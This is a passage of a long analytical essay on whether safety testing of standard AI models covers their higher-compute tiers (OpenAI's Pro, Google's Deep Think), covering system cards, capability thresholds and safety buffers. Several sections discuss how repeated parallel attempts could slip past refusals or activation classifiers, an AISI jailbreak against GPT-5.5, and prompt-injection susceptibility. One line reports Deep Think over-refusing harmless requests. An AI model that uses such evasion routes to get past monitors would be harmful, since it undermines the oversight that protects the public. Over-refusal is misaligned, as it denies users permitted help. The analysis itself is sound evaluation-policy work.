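2. The tier gives users little that they couldn't build for themselves from the standard model.
3. The safeguards work as well on the tier as on the standard model.
4. The standard model isn't so close to a capability threshold that extra compute would carry it across.

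For o3-pro, OpenAI stated only that the underlying model was the same. The GPT-5 card's exception for biology added distance from a threshold as a consideration, and the GPT-5.5 wording added safeguards. The premise about what users could build is outsiders' inference about OpenAI's reasoning.

### The same weights

OpenAI has said that o3-pro, gpt-5-thinking-pro and GPT-5.5 Pro each use the same model as their standard version. Outsiders inferred from this pattern that the same is true of GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro.

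If the weights are the same, the Pro tier has learned the same facts and had the same safety training, which rules out the most serious differences between the two tiers. Each attempt inside Pro should then roughly resemble one by the standard model, at least if it gets a similar amount of time.

But scores can still differ a great deal, and outside tests that OpenAI reports for GPT-5.5 give an idea of how much. AISI found that the model solved 66.7% of its expert-level cyber tasks on a single attempt and 90.5% within five attempts. On Irregular's 11 long attack scenarios, the model's average success rate was 26%, but it solved seven at least once.

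AISI's margins of error are wide, about 16 points for the single-attempt score and 13 for the other. These measures also assume perfect selection, though this matters less in cybersecurity than elsewhere. So the premise appears true, but it supports much less than OpenAI's statement about o3-pro implied.

### What users could build for themselves

One reader who replied to the March complaint suggested a stronger reason for OpenAI's approach. Safety tests on the underlying model are supposed to show that it is safe to release even if someone malicious builds a scaffold around it. If they do, a scaffold built by OpenAI can't make it unsafe.

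The reader accepted that users can't copy Pro exactly, because OpenAI's API hides the model's reasoning. But users can get fairly close by asking the standard model the same question many times and having a model choose the best response. Asking for a summary of the reasoning with each answer would help, because the model that chooses would have more information.

A determined attacker won't stick to the default setting, so a developer needs to know what the model can do in a good scaffold, whether or not it sells one. For the standard model's results to cover Pro, its tests have to include scaffolds at least as strong as Pro. OpenAI used scaffolds in its capability tests "where relevant" and warns that the results are a lower bound, because other scaffolds or longer runs could bring out more capability. It is hard to see how those results could also show that the model is safe in every scaffold.

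OpenAI went further in cybersecurity, running a test called VulnLMP to check whether GPT-5.5 had reached the Critical level. In this test, the model looks for flaws in real, well-defended software such as web browsers. It could follow many lines of investigation in parallel over several days, and a separate system checked its findings. The model produced some credible leads but no complete working exploit. This setup was probably more powerful than an ordinary Pro request, so the result is decent evidence that Pro customers couldn't get Critical-level capability either. It supports the proxy claim much better than the shared weights do.

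The reader also proposed testing the premise directly, by running GPT-5.4 Thinking in a home-made scaffold and comparing it with GPT-5.4 Thinking alone. Adding Pro to the comparison would show how much of Pro's advantage users can reproduce with a scaffold. Nobody in the discussion reported trying this.

Even if a user's own scaffold around the standard model matched Pro's scores, Pro would be easier to misuse. Building a scaffold takes some skill, and running it sends many similar requests through an account, where OpenAI monitors for patterns of suspicious use. A Pro customer can get the same benefit with one request. This difference matters most for novices, and OpenAI's High threshold in biology is about what a model can do for a novice.

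### Safeguards on the higher tier

OpenAI's protection against misuse has several layers, and the proxy claim is more plausible for some than for others.

The claim is easiest to support for the monitor that reads conversations. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI monitors conversations about cybersecurity in the same two stages that it used for biology with GPT-5. The second stage checks what the user is about to receive, so it should work much the same way on Pro's answers as on any others. OpenAI clearly thought Pro needed safeguards too, because it updated the card the day after publication with more information about the API safeguards for both GPT-5.5 and Pro.

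The model's own refusals are harder to predict. On difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.5 avoided forbidden output 97.9% of the time. If its failures were independent, eight attempts would all be acceptable about 84% of the time. If it always failed on the same prompts, the figure would stay at 97.9%. Testing Pro would show which figure is closer. Neither describes ordinary use, because OpenAI chose these prompts to be hard.

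OpenAI already publishes a measure that could narrow this gap. It plots GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks against the number of attacks allowed, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attack. This differs from how Pro works, because the attacker can change the prompt each time, whereas Pro makes several attempts at the same prompt. Still, if the standard model gave no unsafe answers over many attempts at the same prompts, Pro would have few, if any, unsafe answers to select.

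For GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it. In a tier that runs several attempts in parallel, a flagged attempt could either end the whole request or just be dropped. If it were just dropped, the user would effectively get several chances to get past the classifier with one prompt.

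OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports that the company ran its safety evaluations at the models' lowest reasoning settings, which account for most use, and its capability tests at maximum effort. Each choice makes sense for its purpose, but the results on forbidden content therefore come from the setting least like a Pro tier, and extra reasoning doesn't always make refusals more reliable.

The evidence for the standard model may also be incomplete. AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a jailbreak that got harmful answers from GPT-5.5 on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had provided. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. OpenAI reports that the final version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks verified in separate testing campaigns. That is reassuring, but if the results for GPT-5.5 are incomplete,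 using them as a proxy for Pro leaves the same gap.

### GPT-5.5 Pro's scores

OpenAI gives enough results for GPT-5.5 Pro to check roughly how well the standard model's results predict Pro's capabilities. The table combines figures from the cards for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

| Test | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge in biology | 65.00% | Below 80% | 81.67% |
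| The same, counting refusals as correct | 83.8% | Above 84.1% | Not given |
| Biochemistry | 30.97% | 32.32% | 39.26% |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on web applications) | 86.27% | Slightly above earlier models | Slightly above earlier models |
| Capture the flag (hacking puzzles) | 88.23% | Too close to the maximum to be useful | Not run |

The tacit-knowledge test is multiple choice and covers the stages of creating a biological threat. Its questions concern things people usually learn only by working in the field or trying a procedure themselves. OpenAI compares the models with an expert baseline of 80%, based on the most common expert answer to each question. GPT-5.5 scored below this baseline when OpenAI excluded refusals, while Pro scored 81.67%. OpenAI reported the Pro result in a sentence under the chart, with the note "not pictured".

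The difference between 80% and Pro's 81.67% is less serious than it looks, because it is well within noise. According to OpenAI, the test has 60 questions, so these scores represent 48 and 49 correct answers. A model that would get exactly 80% of such questions right in the long run has about a 45% chance of scoring 49 or more on a set of 60, and a 75% model has about a 15% chance. A 95% confidence interval around Pro's score runs from roughly 70% to 89%. OpenAI also suggests in the GPT-5.6 card that small differences on this test may be noise.

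The calculation assumes that Pro's score is based on one answer per question. In the appendix on GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI labels the metric for this test "cons@32", which suggests a consensus of 32 attempts. If OpenAI also scored GPT-5.5 this way, Pro's score would vary less from run to run, but the test would still have only 60 questions. The standard model's score would also already include some of the benefit of parallel attempts, so the comparison would understate what a customer gains by switching from a single standard answer to Pro.

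Refusals affect the score much more than one question does. GPT-5.4 Thinking's score rises by almost 19 points when OpenAI counts refusals and partial answers as correct, which it does to avoid underestimating a model that knows an answer but won't give it. OpenAI later noted that GPT-5.5 had beaten GPT-5.6 Terra's 84.1%, so GPT-5.5 was also above the expert baseline when scored this way.

OpenAI doesn't say how it treated refusals in Pro's score, though the result reported in the sentence just before leaves them out. If Pro's score leaves them out too, Pro may have done better partly because it refused less often. Software that picks the best of several answers might well discard refusals. In that case, the result would reveal a weakness in the safeguards and would be weak evidence about Pro's knowledge of biology. Publishing Pro's refusal rate would show whether it refused less often.

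The biochemistry test covers general skills such as predicting protein structures and the products of chemical reactions. OpenAI describes these skills as correlated with biological risk but not contributing to it directly. GPT-5.5 scored 1.35 points higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 8.29 points higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking. Moving from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5 Pro therefore added about five times as many points as moving from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5.

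OpenAI decided in advance that a jump of 30% between models would call for further investigation. Setting a trigger beforehand is good practice because it stops a developer from choosing a convenient one after seeing the results. OpenAI compares the trigger with GPT-5.5's difference of "1.35%", which implies that it means percentage points. Pro would then have needed about 61% to reach it. If the trigger meant a relative increase of 30%, the threshold would be about 40.3%, only a point above Pro's 39.26%. In its commentary, OpenAI calls GPT-5.5's improvement modest but doesn't discuss Pro's figure, which appears only in the table. It gives neither the number of questions nor a margin of error, so a reader can't check for noise as they can with the tacit-knowledge test.

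The two cyber tests add less evidence. CVE-Bench measures how consistently a model can break into web applications, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro both did slightly better than earlier models. OpenAI didn't run the capture-the-flag puzzles on Pro because GPT-5.5 had already scored close to the maximum. It was fair to save the money, since the test had little room left to show an improvement, but for the same reason the test can't show that the two versions are equally capable.

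### Why the High classification didn't change

None of these scores affected OpenAI's classification of the model. OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in biology, and it did the same for GPT-5.5 and applied the matching safeguards. Once the standard model is High, a somewhat better score from Pro matters only if it brings Pro near Critical.

In biology, Critical means that a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering cycle without a person. GPT-5.5 seems to have been far from that. In one test, it had to pick which of five similar protein designs would bind to its target, and OpenAI found that it had minimal ability to do so. In another, OpenAI's level for concern was an 80% win rate against a freely available design tool, and GPT-5.5's DNA designs fell far below it. In its comments on both tests, OpenAI discusses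 GPT-5.5 and doesn't mention Pro.

A model's distance from a threshold can also change because the developer moves the threshold. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI set the level for concern on the protein test at 50% correct. For GPT-5.6, it lowered the level to 30% after surveying 20 independent experts. Random guessing would score 20%. A developer that skips a test on Pro because the model is far from the threshold should reconsider that decision when it moves the threshold.

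Sometimes a model is further from the threshold than its developer thought. In March 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 hadn't reached High in biology after all, mainly because of a randomised trial in which novices did laboratory work. Of those with access to leading AI models, 5.2% completed a workflow modelling a virus-engineering technique, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The trial's estimate of the average effect across tasks was uncertain, ranging from a moderate reduction in success to more than a doubling. Still, the trial is a good reason not to infer much from one extra correct answer on a multiple-choice test.

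Cybersecurity was also already at High, and OpenAI's scoring there gives the proxy claim some support. GPT-5.5 passed a cyber range scenario if it succeeded in any of 16 trials, and it passed 14 of the 15 scenarios. The capture-the-flag score also gives credit if any of 12 attempts succeeds. These figures therefore already include much of what a higher-compute tier could gain by choosing among separate attempts.

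AI self-improvement is the one area where GPT-5.5 was below High and where a better score from Pro could in principle have changed the classification. To be rated High in this area, a model must match a capable mid-career research engineer. OpenAI used four tests to rule this out for GPT-5.5 and doesn't mention Pro in its comments on them.

For one of the tests, the published score is low enough to make up for this. OpenAI-Proof Q&A consists of 20 problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The best of the three models compared, GPT-5.3-Codex, solved 5.8% on a single attempt, so GPT-5.5 did no better. By the formula for repeated attempts, a tier that always picked the best of eight ordinary GPT-5.5 attempts could score at most about 38%, and probably much less.

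The same calculation doesn't help with the test on debugging research experiments, where GPT-5.5's median score was 50.5%. Eight attempts might fix nearly all of the 41 bugs if the model fails on different ones each time, or no more than a single attempt would if it always fails on the same ones. OpenAI could settle this by running Pro on the test, or by reporting how many of the bugs GPT-5.5 fixed at least once over several runs.

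## Testing the strongest setting and letting it stand for the rest

Google has at times tested Gemini in Deep Think, its higher-compute tier, and used the results to judge the model as a whole. If the strongest setting stays below a capability threshold, the weaker settings probably do too. OpenAI has mostly done the opposite, testing its standard models and arguing that the results also hold for Pro.

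Testing only the higher tier tends to lead to safer mistakes than testing only the standard model. It will more often make a developer overestimate the standard model, which will probably lead to some unnecessary safeguards, whereas a developer that tests only the standard model may miss something the higher tier can do.

### What the inference assumes

Results from the strongest setting can stand for the rest only if extra compute doesn't make the model worse at the dangerous task. Usually it doesn't, but taking a majority vote over several answers lowers accuracy on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong, and slow reasoning can use up time that an agent needed to try different approaches. A higher tier can therefore score below the standard setting on some tests.

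The developer also has to test the strongest setting anyone can get. This is difficult because customers can build their own scaffolds, and the best scaffold a year after launch may well outperform what the developer originally sold.

A test at the strongest setting is much weaker evidence about the other settings when it measures conduct than when it measures capability. A model that can't plan an attack after an hour of reasoning probably can't do it in a minute, but a model that refuses a request after long reasoning might comply when it answers at once.

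If the strongest setting does reach the threshold, the developer learns little about the standard one. It then has to test the standard setting separately or apply the stricter safeguards to both.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* applies the same reasoning to a smaller model, relying on results for Gemini 3 Pro because Flash is less capable. That is reasonable if Flash is weaker at everything that matters for the thresholds, but a developer should check, because a smaller model can do better on some tasks. In OpenAI's cyber range, for example, gpt-5-thinking-mini solved a scenario that the larger gpt-5-thinking never did.

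### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google had launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a card, as Fortune (2025) reported, but it treated Deep Think very differently that summer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August, contains a full evaluation for dangerous capabilities. Google gave "exceptional differences" from the 2.5 Pro models it had already tested as its reason. The benchmark scores support this:

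| Benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge, no tools) | 21.6% | 34.8% |
| IMO 2025 (International Mathematical Olympiad) | 31.6% | 60.7% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 74.2% | 87.6% |

Extra compute explains only part of the gap. Deep Think explores several hypotheses in parallel, but Google also trained it further with new reinforcement learning techniques (which reward successful answers) and more data on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving. Google also gave it a collection of high-quality solutions to math problems.

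Google scored Deep Think's Olympiad result on a single attempt, whereas the other figures it took from the website MathArena, apparently including the one for 2.5 Pro, came from the best of 32 attempts. So a customer who built a simple best-of-32 scaffold around 2.5 Pro would have got about half of Deep Think's score. Even if OpenAI is right that its own Pro is a scaffold around the same model, that argument wouldn't have worked for this version of Deep Think.

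In its most important safety finding, Google judged that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The alert threshold is a lower test result that warns that a model may be near the capability threshold itself, which Google calls a critical capability level. To reach the critical level, a model had to give a poorly resourced attacker enough help with scientific procedures to substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties.

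Fifteen experts, eight from Google and seven from outside, worked through specific attack scenarios with Deep Think. They estimated that it helped substantially more than searching the web with some parts of an attack. Google based its judgement mainly on this exercise and the model's general capabilities. Deep Think also beat every earlier Gemini model on the multiple-choice tests in biology and chemistry, but its answers to open questions didn't consistently get an attacker past all the difficult steps. Outside testers found errors in its answers only an expert would notice.

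At launch, Google couldn't rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level, so it added safeguards, including measures to block dangerous answers, human review of flagged conversations, and limits on use. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) later reported that further analysis had confirmed Deep Think was below the critical level.

The differences were smaller in other areas. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity, and outside testers' interim results showed that Deep Think's cyber abilities were similar to those of earlier models. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, Deep Think did about as well as 2.5 Pro. A developer that looked only at cybersecurity and AI research could easily have concluded that Deep Think didn't need its own evaluation.

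Deep Think also behaved differently from 2.5 Pro, mostly for the better. It improved on 2.5 Pro by 16.3 percentage points in Google's automated test of harmful text, although it refused too many harmless requests. Reporting Deep Think's behavior results in place of 2.5 Pro's would have made 2.5 Pro look safer than it was.

Even this card doesn't cover the strongest version of Deep Think. The Decoder reported that the public version was a faster variant of a model that had earned a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad and sometimes spent hours on a problem. Google gave the gold-medal version only to a select group of mathematicians and researchers, and the card has no separate safety results for it. The safety tests used a preliminary version of Deep Think, with a slightly different prompt and less support for long answers than the released version. Google didn't believe these differences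 meaningfully affected its assessment.

Google may also have tested Deep Think slightly less thoroughly than the standard model. It counted a cyber task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On the easy and medium tasks in one benchmark, it gave Deep Think between 32 and 46 attempts, compared with 50 for each 2.5 Pro model. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of solving the task is about 64% with 50 attempts and about 48% with 32. Deep Think did get 50 attempts on the hard tasks, which matter most for the threshold. But evaluators will always have a reason to run fewer attempts on expensive settings, and results from fewer attempts are a poor basis for saying that everything weaker is safe.

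### Google's safety buffer

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes a "safety buffer" between Google's alert thresholds and its higher critical levels. Google uses the buffer because it doesn't run every test on every version. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of tests won't reach the critical level. It also tests between rounds when it detects a significant jump in capability.

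Suppose that Google could measure a dangerous capability on a scale from 0 to 100, with the alert threshold at 60 and the critical level at 80. If models gain at most 15 points between rounds, then a model that scores 59 today will have successors that score at most 74 by the next round. In general, if A is the alert threshold, C is the critical level and g is the most that models gain between rounds, the buffer is large enough when

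A + g ≤ C

A higher-compute tier adds a further gain, d, which can arrive without any new training. If Google tested only the standard setting, it would need

A + g + d ≤ C

If a tier adds 10 points, the successor in the example could score 84, which is past the critical level. Testing in Deep Think mode avoids this problem because the score already includes those 10 points.

The 2.5 family gives a rough idea of how large d can be. Gemini 2.5 Pro hadn't reached the CBRN alert threshold. Deep Think had, and Google couldn't rule out that it had also reached the critical level. As far as Google could tell at the time, one new tier and its extra training might have used up the entire buffer. The system still worked because Google noticed the jump and tested Deep Think before launch.

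The threshold for a new test therefore matters a great deal. In the August 2025 card, Google said it would evaluate any model that might show an "exceptional" increase in capability. By November, it described a lower threshold under version 3.0 of its framework. A later version of a model would get a further risk assessment if it had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

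Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) sets a second condition, which is that Google must also believe the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. This means Google doesn't have to repeat biology tests when a model gets better at chess, but it leaves more to the company's judgement. Google looks for such increases when it completes a round of post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. A new scaffold or a larger compute budget involves no training, so that check could miss a higher-compute tier.

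Outsiders can't check how much of the buffer remains, because Google generally reports whether a model crossed an alert threshold without giving the threshold's value. Google can also change how it assesses the risk. In November 2025, it found that Gemini 3 Pro was below the CBRN alert threshold, although the model did better than 2.5 Deep Think on one set of biology benchmarks and showed no significant change on another. Google explained that its updated framework was better calibrated to real-world harm. That may be right, but the change means readers can't compare the two results directly.

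### The February 2026 upgrade

Google had called 2.5 Deep Think a model, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) described Deep Think as "an optional setting" of Gemini 3 Pro. Google said in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that it was giving safety testers access to Deep Think before subscribers.

Google released Gemini 3 Deep Think to subscribers on 4 December 2025. *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) reports a score of 41.0% on Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 37.5% in its ordinary setting, so Deep Think added 3.5 points, compared with 13.2 in the 2.5 generation. This fits the idea that extra training accounted for much of 2.5 Deep Think's gain, though the two generations differ in other ways. Google published no separate card for the December release, and its summary of Gemini 3 Pro's safety results includes none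 from Deep Think mode.

The next release drew much more criticism. On 12 February 2026, Google launched what it called a major upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think (9to5Google, 2026). Its score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a hidden rule, rose from 45.1% to 84.6% in ten weeks. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think for complex science and engineering* compares the upgrade with Gemini 3 Pro. In competitive programming, Deep Think's Elo rating was 3,455 and Gemini 3 Pro's was 2,512. By the usual formula, a player that far behind would win fewer than one game in 200. On MMMU-Pro, which tests reasoning about images, Deep Think was only half a point ahead.

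Google's launch announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, includes these benchmark gains but no safety results, and it doesn't name the underlying model. Google AI Ultra subscribers could use the upgrade that day. Google also gave selected researchers, engineers and companies API access to Deep Think for the first time.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, asked whether he had missed the system card. He said that releasing such a large jump in capability without one "seems nuts". He also worried about incentives, because companies are scrutinised for the risks they disclose and may avoid that scrutiny by publishing nothing.

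The main source for Google's reply is Zvi Mowshowitz's paraphrase in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. By his account, Google first made a statement that it had to correct. It then said that the increase in capability didn't technically trigger the requirements of its safety framework, but that it had run additional safety tests anyway and would share them soon. Mowshowitz was glad about the tests but considered both the delay and the claim that they weren't required unacceptable.

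Google's reported position is hard to reconcile with how it described the framework three months earlier. Version 3.0, which Google DeepMind dates to September 2025, was still in force. Nearly doubling a score on a difficult reasoning benchmark looks like a material increase in performance. Google might have replied that results on puzzles and programming contests reveal little about weapons risks, or that a setting isn't a new version of a model. Either argument would have been worth publishing, because readers could then have compared it with the test results.

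### What the upgrade was running on

Commentators at first assumed that the Deep Think upgrade was Gemini 3 Pro in a better scaffold. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) linked the new model's core to the upgrade. Mowshowitz reported that the upgraded Deep Think was a way of running 3.1 Pro.

Because Deep Think was running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and had no card, readers had no published safety results for the underlying model in any setting. If it had been running on Gemini 3 Pro, they could have started from the November 2025 safety report and asked how much a scaffold might add. The name "Gemini 3 Deep Think" fitted both models, so people outside Google couldn't tell which one it used.

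The new model also seems to explain most of the jump. In its ordinary setting, 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, more than double Gemini 3 Pro's score, and Deep Think raised that to 84.6%. Mowshowitz suspected the same was true more generally, but the two releases were hard to compare because Google had published different benchmarks for them.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without Deep Think

Google probably kept its promise to share the tests by publishing the card for 3.1 Pro, which Google DeepMind dates to 19 February. Google ran a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode" and found the model below the alert thresholds for CBRN, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend). In these four areas, Google reports results only for Deep Think mode and uses them to represent the ordinary setting too.

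Google tested both settings in cybersecurity because earlier models had already passed the alert threshold there. The ordinary setting showed more cyber capability than Gemini 3 Pro but remained below the critical level. Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary setting once Google accounted for the cost of running it. Even with a lot of compute, Deep Think's results didn't suggest higher capability.

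This result is good news about the upgrade, but it contradicts the assumption that the most expensive setting is the most capable at everything. It doesn't conflict with AISI's finding that cyber scores rise with larger budgets, because the larger budgets let agents work for longer. An agent attacking a computer learns from each command it runs, so it may gain more from extra steps than from extra thought between them.

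Google's scoring method may also hide some of Deep Think's advantage. In the tests of Gemini 3 Pro, Google ran each cyber challenge between 10 and 200 times and counted it as solved if at least one attempt worked, so the standard score already included much of the benefit of parallel attempts, as in OpenAI's cyber tests of GPT-5.5. Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the older set and none of the 13 in a newer, harder set. If Google used the same challenges for 3.1 Pro, the older set had little room to show an improvement, and the newer one may have been too hard for either setting.

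The cyber result also gives reason to doubt that Deep Think's score reflects the model's best performance on AI research, where Google reported no other score. RE-Bench tasks are like cyber challenges, since an agent writes code, runs it and learns from the result. For Gemini 3 Pro, each attempt had a two-hour limit. If the limit was the same for 3.1 Pro, a slower setting would have had less time for experiments, and the ordinary setting might have done better. Deep Think's average score was 1.27, on a scale where 1 matches a solution written by a human expert. Google said this was below the alert threshold but didn't say by how much.

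Mowshowitz thought the summary was much better than nothing, but considered a few lines per risk a very poor precedent for a model that might be the best in the world. For cybersecurity, the card gives no success rates, budgets or numbers of attempts, so a reader can't tell how much compute Google meant by a high level.

### Capability as a function of spending

The February launch also started an argument about whether it made sense to ask for a Deep Think card. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher known for his work on reasoning models, argued that the critics were missing the real problem, which was that laboratories and safety organisations hadn't adapted to a world where "intelligence is a function of inference compute" (also called test-time compute).

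Brown noted that developers wrote most of their safety frameworks around 2023, before extra compute at answer time made much difference. By 2026, GPT-5.2 performed very differently on the hardest tests at its lowest and highest reasoning settings. Brown argued that anyone willing to build a scaffold and pay for enough compute could already get much better results than Deep Think's. He therefore wanted developers to estimate what a model could do with, say, $1,000 of compute and a very good scaffold. If they did, releasing Deep Think probably wouldn't be a meaningful change in safety compared with Gemini 3 Pro, except that casual users could get a good scaffold more easily.

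Brown treats a capability as a curve showing the best success rate anyone can get from a model at each level of spending. A developer would decide how much a plausible attacker might spend and check whether the curve crosses the threshold before that point. A higher-compute tier matters if it beats the best existing method at the same price.

Google's comment about cost is an example of this reasoning. Suppose that an ordinary attempt at a cyberattack succeeds 10% of the time, while a Deep Think attempt costs ten times as much and succeeds 30% of the time. Deep Think looks three times as capable. But ten independent ordinary attempts cost the same as one Deep Think attempt, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

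1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

An attacker who can see whether an attempt worked is therefore better off buying ordinary attempts. In biology, where answers are harder to check, the setting that gives the better single answer may be the more dangerous one.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, already reports results this way, with a cost beside each score. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, cost $0.96 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-2. Doing the same for dangerous capabilities would be much more expensive. At $1,000 per attempt, 100 tasks with five attempts each would cost $500,000.

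A curve also goes out of date. Prices fall and scaffolds improve, so $1,000 will buy more a year after release than it did at launch. Brown's proposal is still a clear improvement on a single score at an unstated budget. Google has moved some way towards it. Version 3.1 of its framework commits the company to seek "appropriate" scaffolding and compute for its tests, but doesn't specify an amount.

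Mowshowitz replied that Brown's argument meant developers had more testing to do. If Google's scaffold was no better than what customers could already build, then Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro in a similar scaffold when it first released the model, and OpenAI and Anthropic should have done the same with their models. If Google's scaffold was noticeably better, Google needed to test it separately.

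He also argued that much of the difficulty of using more compute lies in working out how to use it. If a developer lets users spend $1,000 on a query with no engineering or further expense, a malicious user gains a lot. Mowshowitz thought that laboratories' safety arguments depend heavily on imperfect barriers like the need for engineering, each of which stops some people.

Brown had already conceded part of this when he mentioned casual users. This matters because Google's CBRN threshold and OpenAI's High threshold in biology are both about people who would struggle to build a good scaffold themselves. So the spending curve needs to include the attacker's skill and time as well as the price of compute, and it will look different for a novice and an expert.

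Both men assumed the upgrade was only a scaffold, but it was more than that, so Brown's comparison with Gemini 3 Pro didn't apply to the release he was defending. His general point still holds, but a spending curve applies only to a particular set of weights, and nobody can use the curve until the developer names them.

### Gemini 4

In late November 2026, Google's list of model cards still had only one card for Deep Think, from August 2025. Google DeepMind's page for Gemini 4 in mid-November listed three models, Argon, Carbon and Hydrogen, and didn't mention a Deep Think version. The list of model cards had an entry for Argon, updated on 13 October, but none for Carbon or Hydrogen.

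Carbon, which was already available by then, outperforms Argon on most of Google's benchmarks. On ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, Carbon scored 54.8% and Argon scored 42.0%. Google's reasoning for Gemini 3 Flash therefore can't justify extending Argon's results to Carbon. The same reasoning might not cover Hydrogen either, because Hydrogen beat Argon at operating a computer by 77.6% to 74.7%.

Google's framework requires an assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. Google may well have assessed Carbon. But the safety section of the Gemini 4 page describes safeguards only for Argon, so a customer choosing Carbon for its higher scores can't tell from that section whether the same safeguards apply.

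## Other reasons given for publishing no card or a late one

Developers have also given reasons for publishing no card, publishing one weeks after launch, or publishing one with little detail that refers readers to an older document. They usually give these reasons for smaller models, previews and updates, which reach far more people than the expensive tiers do.

### "Not a frontier model"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and said it wouldn't publish one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), the argument was that OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, outperformed GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

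Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that system cards are the industry's main tool for telling the public what safety testing a developer has done. In May, when GPT-4.1 came to ChatGPT, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave a fuller explanation. He said the model did about as well as GPT-4o on the standard safety tests, introduced no new ways of interacting with it, and didn't surpass o3 in intelligence. That month OpenAI also opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of test results on forbidden content, jailbreaks, invented facts and conflicting instructions. The hub included some of what a system card would, but it didn't cover dangerous capabilities.

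The comparison with o3 holds up. Google printed scores for several OpenAI models in the April and May 2025 versions of its card for a competing model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), using mostly the developers' own figures:

| Benchmark | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 6.4% | 14.0% (text questions only) | 5.4% | 20.3% |
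| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 71.4% | 79.7% | 66.3% | 83.3% |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 44.9% | 60.4% | 52.9% | 79.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 38.0% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 69.1% |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 62.5% | 13.8% | 41.6% | 49.4% |

By the same measure, GPT-4.5 wasn't a frontier model either, yet OpenAI published a card for it. The small o3-mini beat GPT-4.5 on four of these five benchmarks, and GPT-4.1 beat it on both of the coding ones. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* describes the model as OpenAI's next step in scaling up unsupervised learning, the first and largest stage of training. So OpenAI may have considered GPT-4.5's size but GPT-4.1's benchmark scores when deciding whether each model needed a card.

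A third measure compares a model with the whole industry. Leading developers promised the White House in 2023 to report on major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). GPT-4.1 probably fell outside that promise, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on software repair. But on this reading, a company that stays slightly behind its competitors never has to publish a report.

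The bigger weakness is that "frontier" describes capability, and a card also covers conduct. Readers can learn very little from o3's results about how often GPT-4.1 obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a document. Jurinčić, whose team at the security company SplxAI tested GPT-4.1, told CyberScoop that he saw less of a difference between frontier and fine-tuned models than OpenAI did. His team needed four to five hours to write instructions that worked well with GPT-4.1. He expected many businesses to upgrade from GPT-4o because OpenAI kept comparing the two, and less technical customers would probably reuse their old instructions and be exposed to any new vulnerabilities.

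Many people did use GPT-4.1. When OpenAI and Anthropic later ran safety tests on each other's models, OpenAI listed it as one of four models that had been powering ChatGPT.

"Not a frontier model" could be a good reason to skip the most expensive tests if the developer had defined the term in writing before the release and compared the models on each dangerous capability. Outsiders can check the ordinary benchmarks themselves, but they need the developer to publish the scores for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's later appendix on GPT-5.4 mini made an argument specific to biology, which is far more useful to readers than a label.

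### "Less capable than a model already tested"

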